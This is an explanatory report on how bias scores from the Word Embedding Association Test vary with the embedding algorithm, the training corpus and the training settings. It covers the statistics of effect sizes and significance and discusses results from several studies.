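# How measured bias in word and text embeddings depends on the model, the training text and the language

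## How a bias score is computed from word vectors

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word or a passage of text. Programs use embeddings to search, sort and match text because numbers are easier to compare than wording. In many embeddings, men's names are closer to words about careers and women's names are closer to words about family. Since 2016, researchers have turned social associations like this into scores. Changing the embedding algorithm, the kind of training text or the language can increase a score on the same test, eliminate it or reverse its sign, so the scores don't depend only on the society that produced the text.

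Much of the basic evidence dates from 2017 to 2023 and concerns word vectors, an older kind of embedding that gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. The best-known bias test for word vectors is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), and its formula is still in use. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (Puttick, Rankwiler and colleagues, 2024) builds the test into a toolkit for an EU project on recruitment software, and *RPAM* (2026) applies the formula to models that generate text.

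### From text to vectors

A word vector is a list of numbers, usually around 300 of them. Each number means little by itself, so the useful information comes from comparing one word's list with another's.

Word vectors can be understood as a compressed form of a table that counts how often words occur near each other, with a row and a column for every word. The cell for *nurse* and *hospital* would hold the number of times *hospital* appeared within, say, ten words of *nurse*. The rows for *nurse* and *doctor* would be similar, since both words occur near *hospital*, *patient* and *ward*, but the row for *trombone* would be quite different. An embedding algorithm in effect compresses each long row into a few hundred numbers while keeping similar rows similar, so words with similar contexts get similar vectors.

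This procedure does not separate dictionary meaning from stereotype, or stereotype from fact. Lauscher and Glavaš (2019), in *Are We Consistently Biased?*, describe how gender stereotypes enter the vectors. When writers hold these stereotypes, *man* occurs more often near *programmer* or *engineer* and *woman* more often near *homemaker* or *nurse*, and the vectors reflect the difference. They would reflect it equally well if the writers were only reporting who does which job.

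The main algorithms in this report compute vectors from text in different ways. GloVe fits its vectors to counts of how often words occur near each other across the whole corpus, the text on which an embedding is trained. word2vec moves through the text and learns to predict either the surrounding words from the middle one (skip-gram) or the middle word from the surrounding ones (CBOW). fastText works like word2vec but also builds vectors for pieces of words, so a word's spelling affects its vector.

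To compare two vectors, researchers usually take their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products sum to 24 and each length is 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

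### The Word Embedding Association Test

WEAT is modeled on the Implicit Association Test, a psychological experiment that times people as they sort words into paired categories. People sort faster when flowers and pleasant words share a response than when insects and pleasant words do, and psychologists interpret the difference in speed as an association. WEAT uses cosine similarity between word vectors instead of speed.

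The test needs four word lists. Two hold target words, the groups under comparison, such as men's names (X) and women's names (Y). The other two hold attribute words, the ideas on which the test compares them, such as career (A) and family (B). Each target word w first gets an association of its own:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

For *John*, that is his average cosine with *salary*, *office* and the other career words, minus his average cosine with *home*, *wedding* and the other family words. A positive value means *John* lies closer to career. The test statistic adds up the associations in each target set and takes the difference:

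S = sum of s(x, A, B) over X − sum of s(y, A, B) over Y

A permutation test then checks whether S is unusually large for these words. It pools the target words, splits the pool into two equal halves in every possible way, and recomputes S for each split. The p-value is the share of splits whose S exceeds the S of the original sets. The test is one-sided because it counts only splits that go further in the predicted direction. Two sets of eight words allow 12,870 splits, few enough for a computer to try them all. For longer lists, software tries only a sample of the splits.

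The last quantity is the effect size, the number that most papers report as the amount of bias:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the words in X and Y

Swapping X with Y, or A with B, flips the sign of d, so anyone comparing signs across papers has to check the order of the lists.

The randomness in the p-value comes entirely from the choice of words. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017), which introduced WEAT, explains that the test's "subjects" are words and that variation between the people who wrote the text cannot be observed. A small p-value therefore does not guarantee that a second embedding, even one trained on the same text, would show the same association.

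### The ten original tests

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan took their word lists from earlier psychological studies and ran ten tests, which later papers number T1 to T10. The table lists each test with example words, the number of words in each target set, and the effect sizes in the two embeddings they examined.

| Test | Target words (X vs Y) | Attribute words (A vs B) | Words per target set | d, GloVe | d, word2vec |
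|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Flowers (*aster, tulip*) vs insects (*ant, flea*) | Pleasant (*health, love*) vs unpleasant (*abuse, filth*) | 25 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| T2 | Instruments (*cello, guitar*) vs weapons (*gun, sword*) | As T1 | 25 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| T3 | European American names (*Adam, Harry*) vs African American names (*Alonzo, Jamel*) | Pleasant (*caress, peace*) vs unpleasant (*abuse, crash*) | 32 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
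| T4 | European American names (*Brad, Emily*) vs African American names (*Hakim, Ebony*), from a hiring study | As T3 | 16 (18 for word2vec) | 1.50 | 1.24 |
| T5 | As T4 | Shorter lists: pleasant (*joy, friend*) vs unpleasant (*agony, war*) | 16 (18 for word2vec) | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| T6 | Male names (*John, Paul*) vs female names (*Amy, Lisa*) | Career (*salary, office*) vs family (*home, wedding*) | 8 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
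| T7 | Math (*algebra, geometry*) vs arts (*poetry, dance*) | Male terms (*man, son*) vs female terms (*woman, daughter*) | 8 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| T8 | Science (*physics, NASA*) vs arts (*poetry, Shakespeare*) | Male terms (*brother, he*) vs female terms (*sister, she*) | 8 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| T9 | Mental disease (*sad, gloomy*) vs physical disease (*virus, influenza*) | Temporary (*brief, fleeting*) vs permanent (*always, chronic*) | 6 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
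| T10 | Young people's names (*Tiffany, Brad*) vs old people's names (*Ethel, Edgar*) | As T5 | 8 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

T1 and T2 serve to check the method, since hardly anyone objects to a preference for flowers over insects. Caliskan and colleagues use "bias" for any prior association and "stereotyped" only for those that lead to harm. The names in T4 and T5 come from a field experiment in which economists sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the applicant's name. Résumés with European American names brought 50% more interview offers.

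The main results come from ready-made GloVe vectors of 300 numbers each, trained on Common Crawl, a crawl of the web with 840 billion tokens (roughly, words). All ten tests gave significant results in the expected direction. The paper also compared the vectors with US statistics. In a single-word variant of the test, the female association of 50 occupation words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those jobs. For names that both sexes use, the correlation with census figures was 0.84. The basic numbers are easy to reproduce. A rerun of T7 on a software page from GESIS, a German social science institute, gives 1.055, against 1.06 in the paper.

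The word2vec column comes from the paper's supplement and uses vectors trained on about 100 billion tokens of Google News. Caliskan and colleagues describe the results as substantially similar, and for most rows they are. But T3 fell from 1.41 to 0.58, T5 fell from 1.28 to 0.72, and the T10 effect was no longer significant (p = 0.57). They attribute this to T10's short lists and to the rarity of many names in the news text, which makes the counts behind those names noisier. They may well be right, but the comparison can't settle it because the algorithm and the text changed together. In an earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) had predicted similar results from other corpora and algorithms, and much of the later research in effect tests that prediction.

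### A worked example

Take two men's names with career-versus-family associations of 0.20 and 0.10, and two women's names with −0.05 and −0.15. The numbers are invented.

The men's names average 0.15 and the women's −0.10, a gap of 0.25. The test statistic is the difference between the two groups' sums, 0.30 − (−0.20) = 0.50. The effect size is the gap divided by the standard deviation of all four associations. Their mean is 0.025, and their deviations from it are 0.175, 0.075, −0.075 and −0.175, whose squares sum to 0.0725. Dividing that sum by four and taking the square root gives the population standard deviation, 0.135, and an effect size of about 1.86. Dividing by three instead gives the sample standard deviation, 0.155, and an effect size of about 1.61.

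Both versions are used under the same name. According to the supplement of *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, which extended WEAT to whole sentences in 2019, the original code used the sample version. WEFE, a Python library for bias tests, uses the population version. The two differ by 15% with four words and by 3% with sixteen.

Four words can be divided between two sets of two in six ways, and the real split has the largest S. The original formula counts only splits with a strictly larger S, so p is zero. The 2019 supplement also counts ties, which include the real split itself, so p is 1/6, the lowest value possible under that rule with two words per set. The same four numbers therefore give an effect size near the top of the scale, but whether the result is statistically significant depends on whether ties are counted.

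Dividing every association by ten, to 0.020, 0.010, −0.005 and −0.015, shrinks the gap to 0.025 and the standard deviation to 0.0135, so their ratio, the effect size, is still 1.86. Adding 0.30 to all four original values also leaves the effect size at 1.86, even though the women's names then lie closer to career than to family too.

So a large effect size can come from tiny differences in cosine, and this happens in real models. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) measured GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Randomly chosen vectors had an average cosine of 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003, so practically all of them pointed the same way. The effect size for T3 was still 1.24. It fell to 0.57 after a correction that spreads the vectors evenly over all directions.

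### Why the effect size stops at 2

The ceiling follows from how the standard deviation splits up. Write Δ for the gap between the two set means, and W for the average squared distance of each word's association from the mean of its own set. Because the sets are equally large, the overall mean lies exactly halfway between the set means, Δ/2 from each. The population variance of all the associations is then

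σ² = W + (Δ/2)²

W cannot be negative, so σ is at least |Δ|/2, and Δ/σ must lie between −2 and 2. In the worked example, W is 0.0025 and (Δ/2)² is 0.015625, which add up to the variance of 0.018125 found above. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) proves the same bound in a different way.

When W is zero, all the words within a set have the same association, and the effect size reaches 2 no matter how far apart the two sets are. A high score therefore reflects uniformity within the sets as much as distance between them. Schröder and colleagues point out that a change in the spread alone can change the score while the groups remain just as separable.

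With one word per target set, there is no spread within either set, and the effect size calculated with the population standard deviation is always 2 or −2. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) compared *dog* with *cat* on *womanly* against *manly* and got a test statistic of only 0.001 but an effect size of 2.0. An audit would use more than one word per set, but short lists of near-synonyms also tend to push the effect size toward these extremes.

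With the sample standard deviation, the maximum effect size is slightly lower, at 1.94 for eight words per set, so the 1.89 for T6 in word2vec is close to the maximum. This upper limit also makes it awkward to use the psychologist Jacob Cohen's labels for small, medium and large effects (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8), as papers on WEAT have done from 2016 to 2026. Cohen's own measure divides by the spread within the groups and has no upper limit, and the worked example would score 5 on it.

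### When an effect size becomes significant

When the target words are split in half at random, the gap between the two halves averages zero and has a standard deviation of 2σ/√N, where N is the total number of target words and σ is their sample standard deviation. The real gap is therefore d√N/2 of those standard deviations from zero. If the random gaps roughly follow a normal curve, as the original code also assumed, the real gap must be at least 1.645 of those standard deviations above zero to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

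With eight words per set, N is 16, and d has to reach 0.82 in the sample version or 0.85 in the population version. An ordinary t-test on the two sets gives the same 0.85. For T7, the rule predicts p = 0.017 for GloVe and 0.026 for word2vec, close to the published values of 0.018 and 0.027, which are rounded up.

In T6, T7, T8 and T10, an effect that is large by Cohen's labels can fail to reach significance. The threshold for significance is lower for longer word lists. It is about 0.41 for T3, 0.47 for T1 and T2, 0.58 for T4 and T5 (16 words per set), and 0.95 for T9. The word2vec score of 0.58 on T3 was significant because that test has 32 names per set, but the same score on T6 would not have been significant.

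Near the significance threshold, a small change in effect size can change whether a result is significant. With eight words per set, an effect size of 0.90 has a p-value of about 0.04, and one of 0.75 has a p-value of about 0.07. An audit that reports only "bias found" or "no bias found" would put those two embeddings in opposite categories. Ono and colleagues found a larger change when they corrected the geometry of one model's vectors, which raised its effect size on T10 from 0.49 to 0.92. Across seven models and the ten tests, the correction made 12 of their 70 results lose significance and 10 gain it.

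A result below the threshold is weak evidence either way. Schröder and colleagues note that WEAT can confirm a stereotype but cannot show that none exists. For example, if each target set has one word scoring 0.20 and one scoring −0.20, the effect size is zero, even though every word is clearly more associated with one attribute set than the other.

### What stands between society and the score

The first choice is the training text. Common Crawl contains whatever its crawler collected, and Caliskan and colleagues state that such corpora do not represent any one population. The second choice is the algorithm. They report that compressing the co-occurrence counts into a few hundred numbers per word strengthens the signal considerably, and that pilot experiments on raw counts gave much weaker results. The third choice is the settings, such as the ten-word window and the 300 numbers per vector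 in the GloVe run, which another team could reasonably have set differently.

The choice of test words may be the easiest of these choices to underrate. Caliskan and colleagues dropped some African American names because they were too rare in the corpus, then dropped as many European American names at random to keep the sets equal. In a deliberately extreme example from Ethayarajh and colleagues, *door* is more male than *curtain* when the attribute words are *masculine* and *feminine*, but more female than *curtain* when they are *man* and *woman*. They also prove, under idealised conditions, that a word with no gender lean in the training text gets an association of zero only if the two attribute words are equally frequent. *Man* and *woman* are about equally frequent in most corpora, but pleasant and unpleasant words may not be.

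The last choice is the scoring rule, and even a fixed rule can be calculated in more than one way, as the two standard deviations show. Each of these choices can change the bias score even when the society being studied stays the same. The effect of the algorithm is the easiest to isolate, because a researcher can run several algorithms on the same text.

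## The same text processed by different algorithms

In 2019, Lauscher and Glavaš ran the WEAT tests on vectors that four algorithms had computed from English Wikipedia. For male and female names against career and family words (T6), the three embeddings that include the names gave almost the same effect size. For European American and African American names against pleasant and unpleasant words (T3 to T5), GloVe gave effect sizes of 1.16 to 1.40, which indicate strong racial bias, while CBOW and fastText gave small negative values, which indicate none.

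The algorithms fit their vectors to different quantities, and the details suggest several places where an association could grow or shrink.

### What each algorithm optimizes

Skip-gram adjusts its vectors so that each middle word predicts its neighbors. Every word has two vectors: a word vector w for its turns in the middle and a context vector c for its turns as a neighbor. An exact prediction would require a comparison with the whole vocabulary at every step, so word2vec uses a shortcut, negative sampling. For each real pair of middle word and neighbor, it draws k random words as noise and adjusts the vectors to increase

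log σ(c · w) + sum over the k noise words of log σ(−c′ · w)

Here c′ is the context vector of a noise word, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The first term grows when a real pair has a large dot product (the numerator of the cosine). The second grows when the middle word has a low dot product with the noise words. Common words are used as noise more often than rare ones, but not in full proportion to their frequency. Under the rule in *Improving Word Representations* (2019), a word's chance of being used is proportional to its frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word 10,000 times as common as another is used as noise only 1,000 times as often.

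If a pair of words occurs n times in the text and m times as noise, it contributes n log σ(x) + m log σ(−x) to the total, where x is the dot product of their vectors. That expression is largest at x = log(n/m), which is the pair's target. A pair with 20 occurrences in the text and 10 as noise has a target of log 2, or 0.69. If a pair never occurs in the text, its dot product has no lower limit, and training pushes the two vectors further apart each time the pair occurs as noise. A few hundred numbers per word can't satisfy all these targets at once, so the vectors only approximate them.

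CBOW reverses the prediction by averaging the neighbors' vectors and using the average to predict the middle word, again with negative sampling. A name's vector changes only as part of an average of perhaps ten vectors, so a single informative sentence changes it less. This might weaken associations for rare words, which appear in few sentences.

Both versions of word2vec can also skip many occurrences of common words. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) gives the probability of skipping an occurrence as 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's share of the text and t is a small constant such as 0.00001. With that value of t, a word that makes up 0.1% of the text loses 90% of its occurrences. The attribute words of T7 and T8 include *he*, *his*, *she* and *her*, which are common enough to lose most of their occurrences.

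In GloVe's table of counts, X_ij is the number of times word j occurs in the window around word i, with nearer occurrences counting for more. GloVe minimizes

sum over i, j of f(X_ij) · (w_i · c_j + b_i + b′_j − log X_ij)²

The two b terms account for how common each word is overall. *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (2021) explains that the weight f gives common co-occurrences more influence. GloVe gives no weight to pairs of words that never occur together, whereas skip-gram pushes their vectors apart. Most of the pleasant and unpleasant words probably never occur near a rare name, so the two algorithms treat most of that name's pairs differently.

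They also differ in what they keep after training. word2vec normally keeps one of each word's two vectors and discards the other, while GloVe normally adds the two together. The dot product of two such sums is

(w₁ + c₁) · (w₂ + c₂) = w₁ · w₂ + c₁ · c₂ + w₁ · c₂ + c₁ · w₂

Training fits the last two terms to how often the two words occur near each other. If *John* often occurs near *office*, this directly raises their similarity in GloVe, but in word2vec it does so only to the extent that they also have similar neighboring words in the text.

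fastText is skip-gram with spelling added. Its vector for a word combines a vector for the whole word with vectors for its letter sequences, three to six letters long. *Fish* and *fishing* then share part of their vectors, and a rare word can borrow from better-known words that look like it. On a bias test this could work in either direction. *Grandfather* and *grandmother* share *grand* and *ther*, which pulls the male and female attribute words of T8 together and should weaken the score. But the math words of T7 include *computation*, *equations* and *addition*, which share *tion*. Shared spelling could make such a target set more uniform, and WEAT gives uniform sets a higher effect size.

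*Dict2vec* (Tissier, Gravier and Habrard, 2017) adds dictionaries to skip-gram, using definitions of about 200,000 words from four online dictionaries. Two words form a strong pair if each appears in the other's definition, like *car* and *vehicle*, and a weak pair if only one does, like *car* and *road*. For each word in the text, training also draws four strong and five weak partners and moves their vectors closer to the word's, with weights of 0.8 for strong partners and 0.45 for weak ones. Training never uses a word's partners as its noise words, but this removed only about 2% of the noise pairs. Other strong pairs come from an earlier embedding. If two words form a strong pair, the five words closest to each of them in that embedding become strong partners of the other. Any stereotype in the earlier embedding could therefore enter the new one.

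### The results on English Wikipedia

An asterisk in the table marks effect sizes that Lauscher and Glavaš list as not significant at the 5% level. Dict2vec has no scores on the tests with first names because most of the names are missing from its vocabulary.

| Test | CBOW | GloVe | fastText | Dict2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 Flowers/insects, pleasant/unpleasant | 1.20 | 1.41 | 1.67 | 1.35 |
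| T2 Instruments/weapons, pleasant/unpleasant | 1.38 | 1.45 | 1.55 | 1.66 |
| T3 European/African American names, pleasant/unpleasant | −0.28* | 1.16 | −0.09* | – |
| T4 As T3, names from the hiring study | −0.35* | 1.36 | −0.17* | – |
| T5 As T4, shorter attribute lists | −0.36* | 1.40 | −0.18* | – |
| T6 Male/female names, career/family | 1.78 | 1.75 | 1.83 | – |
| T7 Math/arts, male/female | 1.28 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.48 |
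| T8 Science/arts, male/female | 0.39* | 1.28* | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| T9 Mental/physical disease, temporary/permanent | 1.55 | 1.35 | 1.72 | 1.69 |
| T10 Young/old people's names, pleasant/unpleasant | 0.09* | 1.17 | −0.61* | – |

Nearly all the disagreement is in the four tests that match first names with pleasant and unpleasant words (T3, T4, T5 and T10). On T4, GloVe and CBOW differ by 1.71 on a scale with a total range of 4. The negative values are not evidence of a reversed bias because, assuming all the names were in the vocabulary, they all lie within about 1.2 standard deviations of zero, and random splits of the same names often produce values in that range.

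The scores on T6 may overstate the agreement a little, because embeddings with quite different gaps in cosine can all score around 1.8 when the ceiling is 2. On T7, where scores are further from the ceiling, the first three algorithms still score between 1.16 and 1.30. Fersini, Candelieri and Pastore (2023) later compared released vectors in *On the Generalization of Projection-Based Gender Debiasing in Word Embedding* and also judged word2vec, fastText and GloVe consistent with each other on gender, although the vectors came from different corpora.

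CBOW's T8 score of 0.39 is oddly low, given that its T7 score is 1.28 and the two tests share seven of their eight arts words and five of their eight male words.

The asterisk marking GloVe's T8 score as not significant is probably a misprint. It also appears in the published PDF, but Lauscher and Glavaš write that GloVe is biased on all tests. With eight words per set, an effect size of 1.28 is far above the significance threshold of about 0.85 and has a p-value of roughly 0.006. GloVe's T7 score is lower but has no asterisk, and neither does the T8 score in the paper's comparison of corpora, which appears to use the same GloVe vectors. *A General Framework for Implicit and Explicit Debiasing* (2019), a follow-up by Lauscher, Glavaš and two colleagues, also reports GloVe's T8 score as 1.28 but marks it as significant.

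### Cosine against Euclidean distance

Lauscher and Glavaš also checked whether their results depended on cosine similarity. They recomputed the ten tests on the fastText vectors with Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the end points of two vectors. To one decimal place, eight of the effect sizes stayed the same, and those for T5 and T10 changed by 0.1. Some agreement is expected, because for vectors of length 1 the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos(u, v), so the closest pairs by one measure are also the closest by the other. The two measures can rank pairs differently only when the vectors differ in length.

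*Measuring Biases of Word Embeddings* (Azarpanah and Farhadloo, 2021) compared cosine with Euclidean distance on released GloVe and word2vec vectors. Averaged over ten bias tests, the effect size in GloVe was 1.39 with cosine and 1.41 with Euclidean distance, and in word2vec it was 1.13 with both. Switching from cosine to Euclidean distance changed the results of some name tests more. In word2vec, T3 rose from 0.58 to 0.78 and T5 fell from 0.72 to 0.43.

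Azarpanah and Farhadloo also tried Mahalanobis distance, which rescales each direction according to how widely the attribute words spread along it. With this measure, the number of significant tests fell from nine to three in GloVe and from seven to five in word2vec. But they had to estimate that spread in 300 dimensions from fewer than 300 words per list, even after adding synonyms, so part of the drop may come from a poor estimate.

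### Why the algorithms might disagree

Lauscher and Glavaš suggest two hypotheses to explain their results but did not test either. The first is that fastText is more resilient to bias from co-occurrence because it uses letter sequences, which make its vectors depend partly on spelling. Their own results fit this badly, since fastText scores higher than CBOW and GloVe on all six tests outside the four with disputed name effects. CBOW doesn't use letter sequences, yet its scores on T3 to T5 are even lower than fastText's.

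CBOW and fastText also both use negative sampling and normally discard one of each word's two vectors. Either practice could have weakened the name effects, but negative sampling can't be enough by itself. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan measured an effect of 1.24 on T4 in the word2vec vectors from Google News, which were also trained with negative sampling. The text and the algorithm probably act together here, perhaps because Wikipedia mentions some of these names too rarely.

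The second hypothesis concerns Dict2vec, whose large effects seemed counterintuitive to Lauscher and Glavaš because they expected dictionaries to be more objective than an encyclopedia. They believe the dictionary links pass existing associations on to related words. If *nurse* is already close to *she*, for example, a link between *nurse* and *midwife* would pull *midwife* closer to *she* too. The strong pairs taken from an earlier embedding make this explanation more plausible.

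It is less clear whether Dict2vec's scores need explaining. On the five tests with Dict2vec scores, its average effect size is 1.50, against 1.51 for fastText, 1.33 for GloVe and 1.16 for CBOW. The study left out plain skip-gram, which would be the right baseline. According to Tissier and colleagues, Dict2vec becomes skip-gram when the weights for both kinds of word pairs are zero, so training it twice on the same text, with and without the weights, would directly test whether they affect measured bias. The same approach would work for fastText, whose users can switch off the letter sequences.

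### What one embedding per algorithm can show

The 2019 study uses one embedding for each algorithm. It doesn't report the window size, vector length, number of passes through the text or random seed for any of them, so a reader can't tell whether the settings were the same.

Comparisons of this kind often don't use the same settings for every algorithm. Tissier and colleagues trained word2vec, fastText and Dict2vec on Wikipedia with a window of five words, five noise words per pair and five passes over the text, but they ran GloVe with the settings from its own paper. If the vectors in the 2019 study were trained the same way, the GloVe column reflects different settings as well as a different objective. Window size could matter a good deal for a bias test. If *salary* comes eight words after *John*, the two count as neighbors in a window of ten but not in a window of five.

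The follow-up study gives some idea of how much a score can change when the algorithm stays the same. Its fastText scores on T1 and T8 are unchanged, and GloVe's T1 score differs by only 0.03, but CBOW's T8 score rose from 0.39 to 0.81. Both papers describe the vectors only as CBOW trained on Wikipedia, and neither explains the difference. Another random seed, other settings or a different copy of Wikipedia could have caused it. The new score still falls just short of significance, but the shift of 0.42 is almost half the original gap between CBOW and GloVe on this test, so a low T8 score can't be treated as a property of CBOW. The gaps of 1.4 to 1.8 on T3 to T5 are harder to attribute to an unlucky training run, though only repeated training could rule that out.

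The order of the algorithms also changes with the scoring rule. Lauscher and colleagues applied the Embedding Coherence Test to the T8 words. The test averages the science words into one vector and the arts words into another, ranks the gendered words by their similarity to each, and correlates the two rankings. A high correlation means little bias. GloVe scored 0.84, fastText about 0.74 and CBOW −0.24, so CBOW has the highest bias on this test, although it has the lowest on WEAT.

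### Comparisons with equal settings

In *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2026) trained skip-gram, CBOW, GloVe and fastText with the same ten-word window, vector length of 200 numbers and cutoff for rare words. They used English-language tweets from 2018 and trained separate embeddings for each of the 50 US states and Washington, D.C. Their bias score measures how far a list of words leans toward the female end of a line between the average male and female word vectors. They then compared the scores with statistics for each state.

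The link was in the same direction with all four algorithms. For instance, women earned less relative to men in states where words about threat (*dangerous*, *toxic*) leaned more female. The strength of the link varied, as the table shows. Each percentage is the share of the variation among states that the bias score accounts for.

| Word list and statistic | Skip-gram | CBOW | GloVe | fastText |
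|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat words and the pay gap | 61% | 37% | 30% | 38% |
| Crime words and women's share of state legislators | 49% | 33% | 19% | 17% |
| Science and alumni words and women's share of math and computing degrees | 30% | 28% | 30% | 26% |

Friedman and colleagues ran fastText in its skip-gram form, so comparing the first and last columns comes close to isolating the effect of letter sequences. Adding them reduced the percentage by more than a third for threat words and by about two-thirds for crime words, but by little for science words. Spelling may have diluted the gender signal because the corpora were fairly small, with at most 10 million tweets each. The percentages don't show whether spelling made the bias scores themselves smaller, since an algorithm could give high scores in every state and still match the statistics poorly. All the percentages are also probably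 too high, because Friedman and colleagues selected words from each list by how well they fit the same states.

Other studies vary the settings. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) compares 78 embeddings trained on one copy of Wikipedia with its words shuffled into random order: 6 from GloVe, 36 from skip-gram and 36 from fastText. The settings include windows of 2, 5 and 10 words, with and without the addition of context vectors. Shuffling removes the real associations between words, but similarity still depended on word frequency in all 78 embeddings. In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021), training with fewer passes through the text changed the reliability figures for skip-gram but not the overall trends.

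In *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019) measured bias by averaging how strongly job titles align with a gender direction. Training settings, chiefly vector length, changed this score more than the choice of corpus did, and sometimes changed which corpus ranked as more biased. Mirzaev and colleagues advise against publishing such a score without the full configuration. A fair comparison of corpora would also need to use the same algorithm and settings for each.

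## The same algorithm trained on different kinds of text

Lauscher and Glavaš also compared types of text in their 2019 study, running the ten WEAT tests on three sets of GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, Common Crawl and a corpus of tweets. The three sets may have been trained with different settings. Asterisks again mark effect sizes that are not significant at the 5% level.

| Test | Wikipedia | Common Crawl | Tweets |
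|---|---|---|---|
| T1 Flowers/insects, pleasant/unpleasant | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| T2 Instruments/weapons, pleasant/unpleasant | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| T3 European/African American names, pleasant/unpleasant | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| T4 As T3, names from the hiring study | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| T5 As T4, shorter attribute lists | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| T6 Male/female names, career/family | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| T7 Math/arts, male/female | 1.2 | 1.1 | −0.2* |
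| T8 Science/arts, male/female | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.6* |
| T9 Mental/physical disease, temporary/permanent | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.7* |
| T10 Young/old people's names, pleasant/unpleasant | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.8* |

The average effect size is 1.46 for Common Crawl, 1.37 for Wikipedia and 0.88 for tweets. Lauscher and Glavaš expected noisy web text to score a little higher than an encyclopedia, but were surprised that tweets scored lower than Wikipedia on every test. They call for further investigation.

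Measured bias fell by only 0.1 to 0.2 in the three tests with European American and African American names, but by 1.4 in T7, where it changed sign. By contrast, when the algorithm changed, the results were similar for T7 and varied most for the tests with those names.

In the tweet vectors, the T7 association is gone, but T8, T9 and T10 still have effect sizes of 0.6 to 0.8. Lauscher and Glavaš write that the biases in all four tests are not significantly present, but the word lists for T8 to T10 are so short that an effect size must reach about 0.85, or 0.95 for T9, to be significant. T10 has a p-value of roughly 0.06. None of these p-values tests the difference between two corpora, because each compares an embedding only with random splits of its own words.

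### What else differed between the three embeddings

The study doesn't name the GloVe files, their vector lengths or the amount of text behind them. The Common Crawl vectors were probably the ready-made ones that Caliskan and colleagues had used. Their scores on T6 to T9, converted to the population standard deviation, round to the same four values. If the other two sets also came from GloVe's developers, the differences are known. Stanford NLP's *GloVe* page lists these files:

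| | Wikipedia | Common Crawl | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Wikipedia 2014 plus Gigaword, a news collection | Web pages | 2 billion tweets |
| Tokens | 6 billion | 840 billion | 27 billion |
| Vocabulary | 400,000 | 2.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Capital letters | Removed | Kept | Removed |
| Longest vectors | 300 numbers | 300 numbers | 200 numbers |

A shortage of text can't explain the low Twitter scores in these files, since the Twitter corpus is more than four times as large as the Wikipedia one. When they compare languages, Lauscher and Glavaš suggest that larger corpora should show more bias because they contain more contexts that could express it. By that reasoning, the tweets should have scored higher.

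The Wikipedia and Twitter files are both in lower case, so capitalization can't explain the gap between them either. It does complicate comparisons with Common Crawl, because in lower-case text the name *Ebony* has the same vector as the wood, and the name *Joy* has the same vector as the pleasant word *joy*.

Vector length remains a possible cause, because the Twitter vectors have at most 200 dimensions and the Wikipedia vectors may have had 300. Tweet length is another possible cause, since two billion tweets with 27 billion tokens average 13 or 14 tokens each. If training counts neighbors only within a tweet, a word has about a dozen of them, while in running text a window of ten words on each side gives it 20.

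Researchers often change settings along with the corpus. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), for example, uses vectors of 75 numbers for a Wikipedia sample of 17 million tokens and vectors of 200 numbers for 976 million tokens of the *New York Times*. In July 2025, Stanford released vectors trained on 2024 Wikipedia and Gigaword that are a closer match for the Twitter file. One version has 200 numbers per vector and a vocabulary of 1.2 million, so rerunning the ten tests on it would remove the differences in vector length and vocabulary size. The amount of text would still differ, at 11.9 billion tokens against 27 billion for Twitter.

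### Less bias in the text, or less for the test to detect

People on Twitter may express weaker stereotypes than Wikipedia's writers do, or the test words may work less well in tweets. T2 offers a rough check, because Twitter users have no obvious reason to like guns more or guitars less. Yet T2 fell from 1.5 to 1.0, and T6, T9 and T10 fell by similar amounts (0.4 to 0.6). Noisier tweet vectors could explain all four drops, but not why the tests with African American names hardly changed.

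T7 probably needs a separate explanation. Students of both sexes may complain on Twitter about school subjects like *algebra*, *geometry* and *calculus*, whereas Wikipedia's mathematics articles mention many male mathematicians. If so, tweets really would link math less closely to men. But *man*, *boy* and *girl* are also exclamations and forms of address in informal English, and if these uses dominate, the test no longer measures what it was built to measure. Both explanations are guesses, because Lauscher and Glavaš did not count how often, or in what sense, the test words occur in each corpus.

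Some gender associations in tweets correlate with conditions outside Twitter. For example, Friedman and colleagues found a link between the gender associations of science and alumni words and women's share of math and computing degrees. A score of −0.2 on one list of math words is therefore poor evidence that Twitter is free of gender stereotypes about science.

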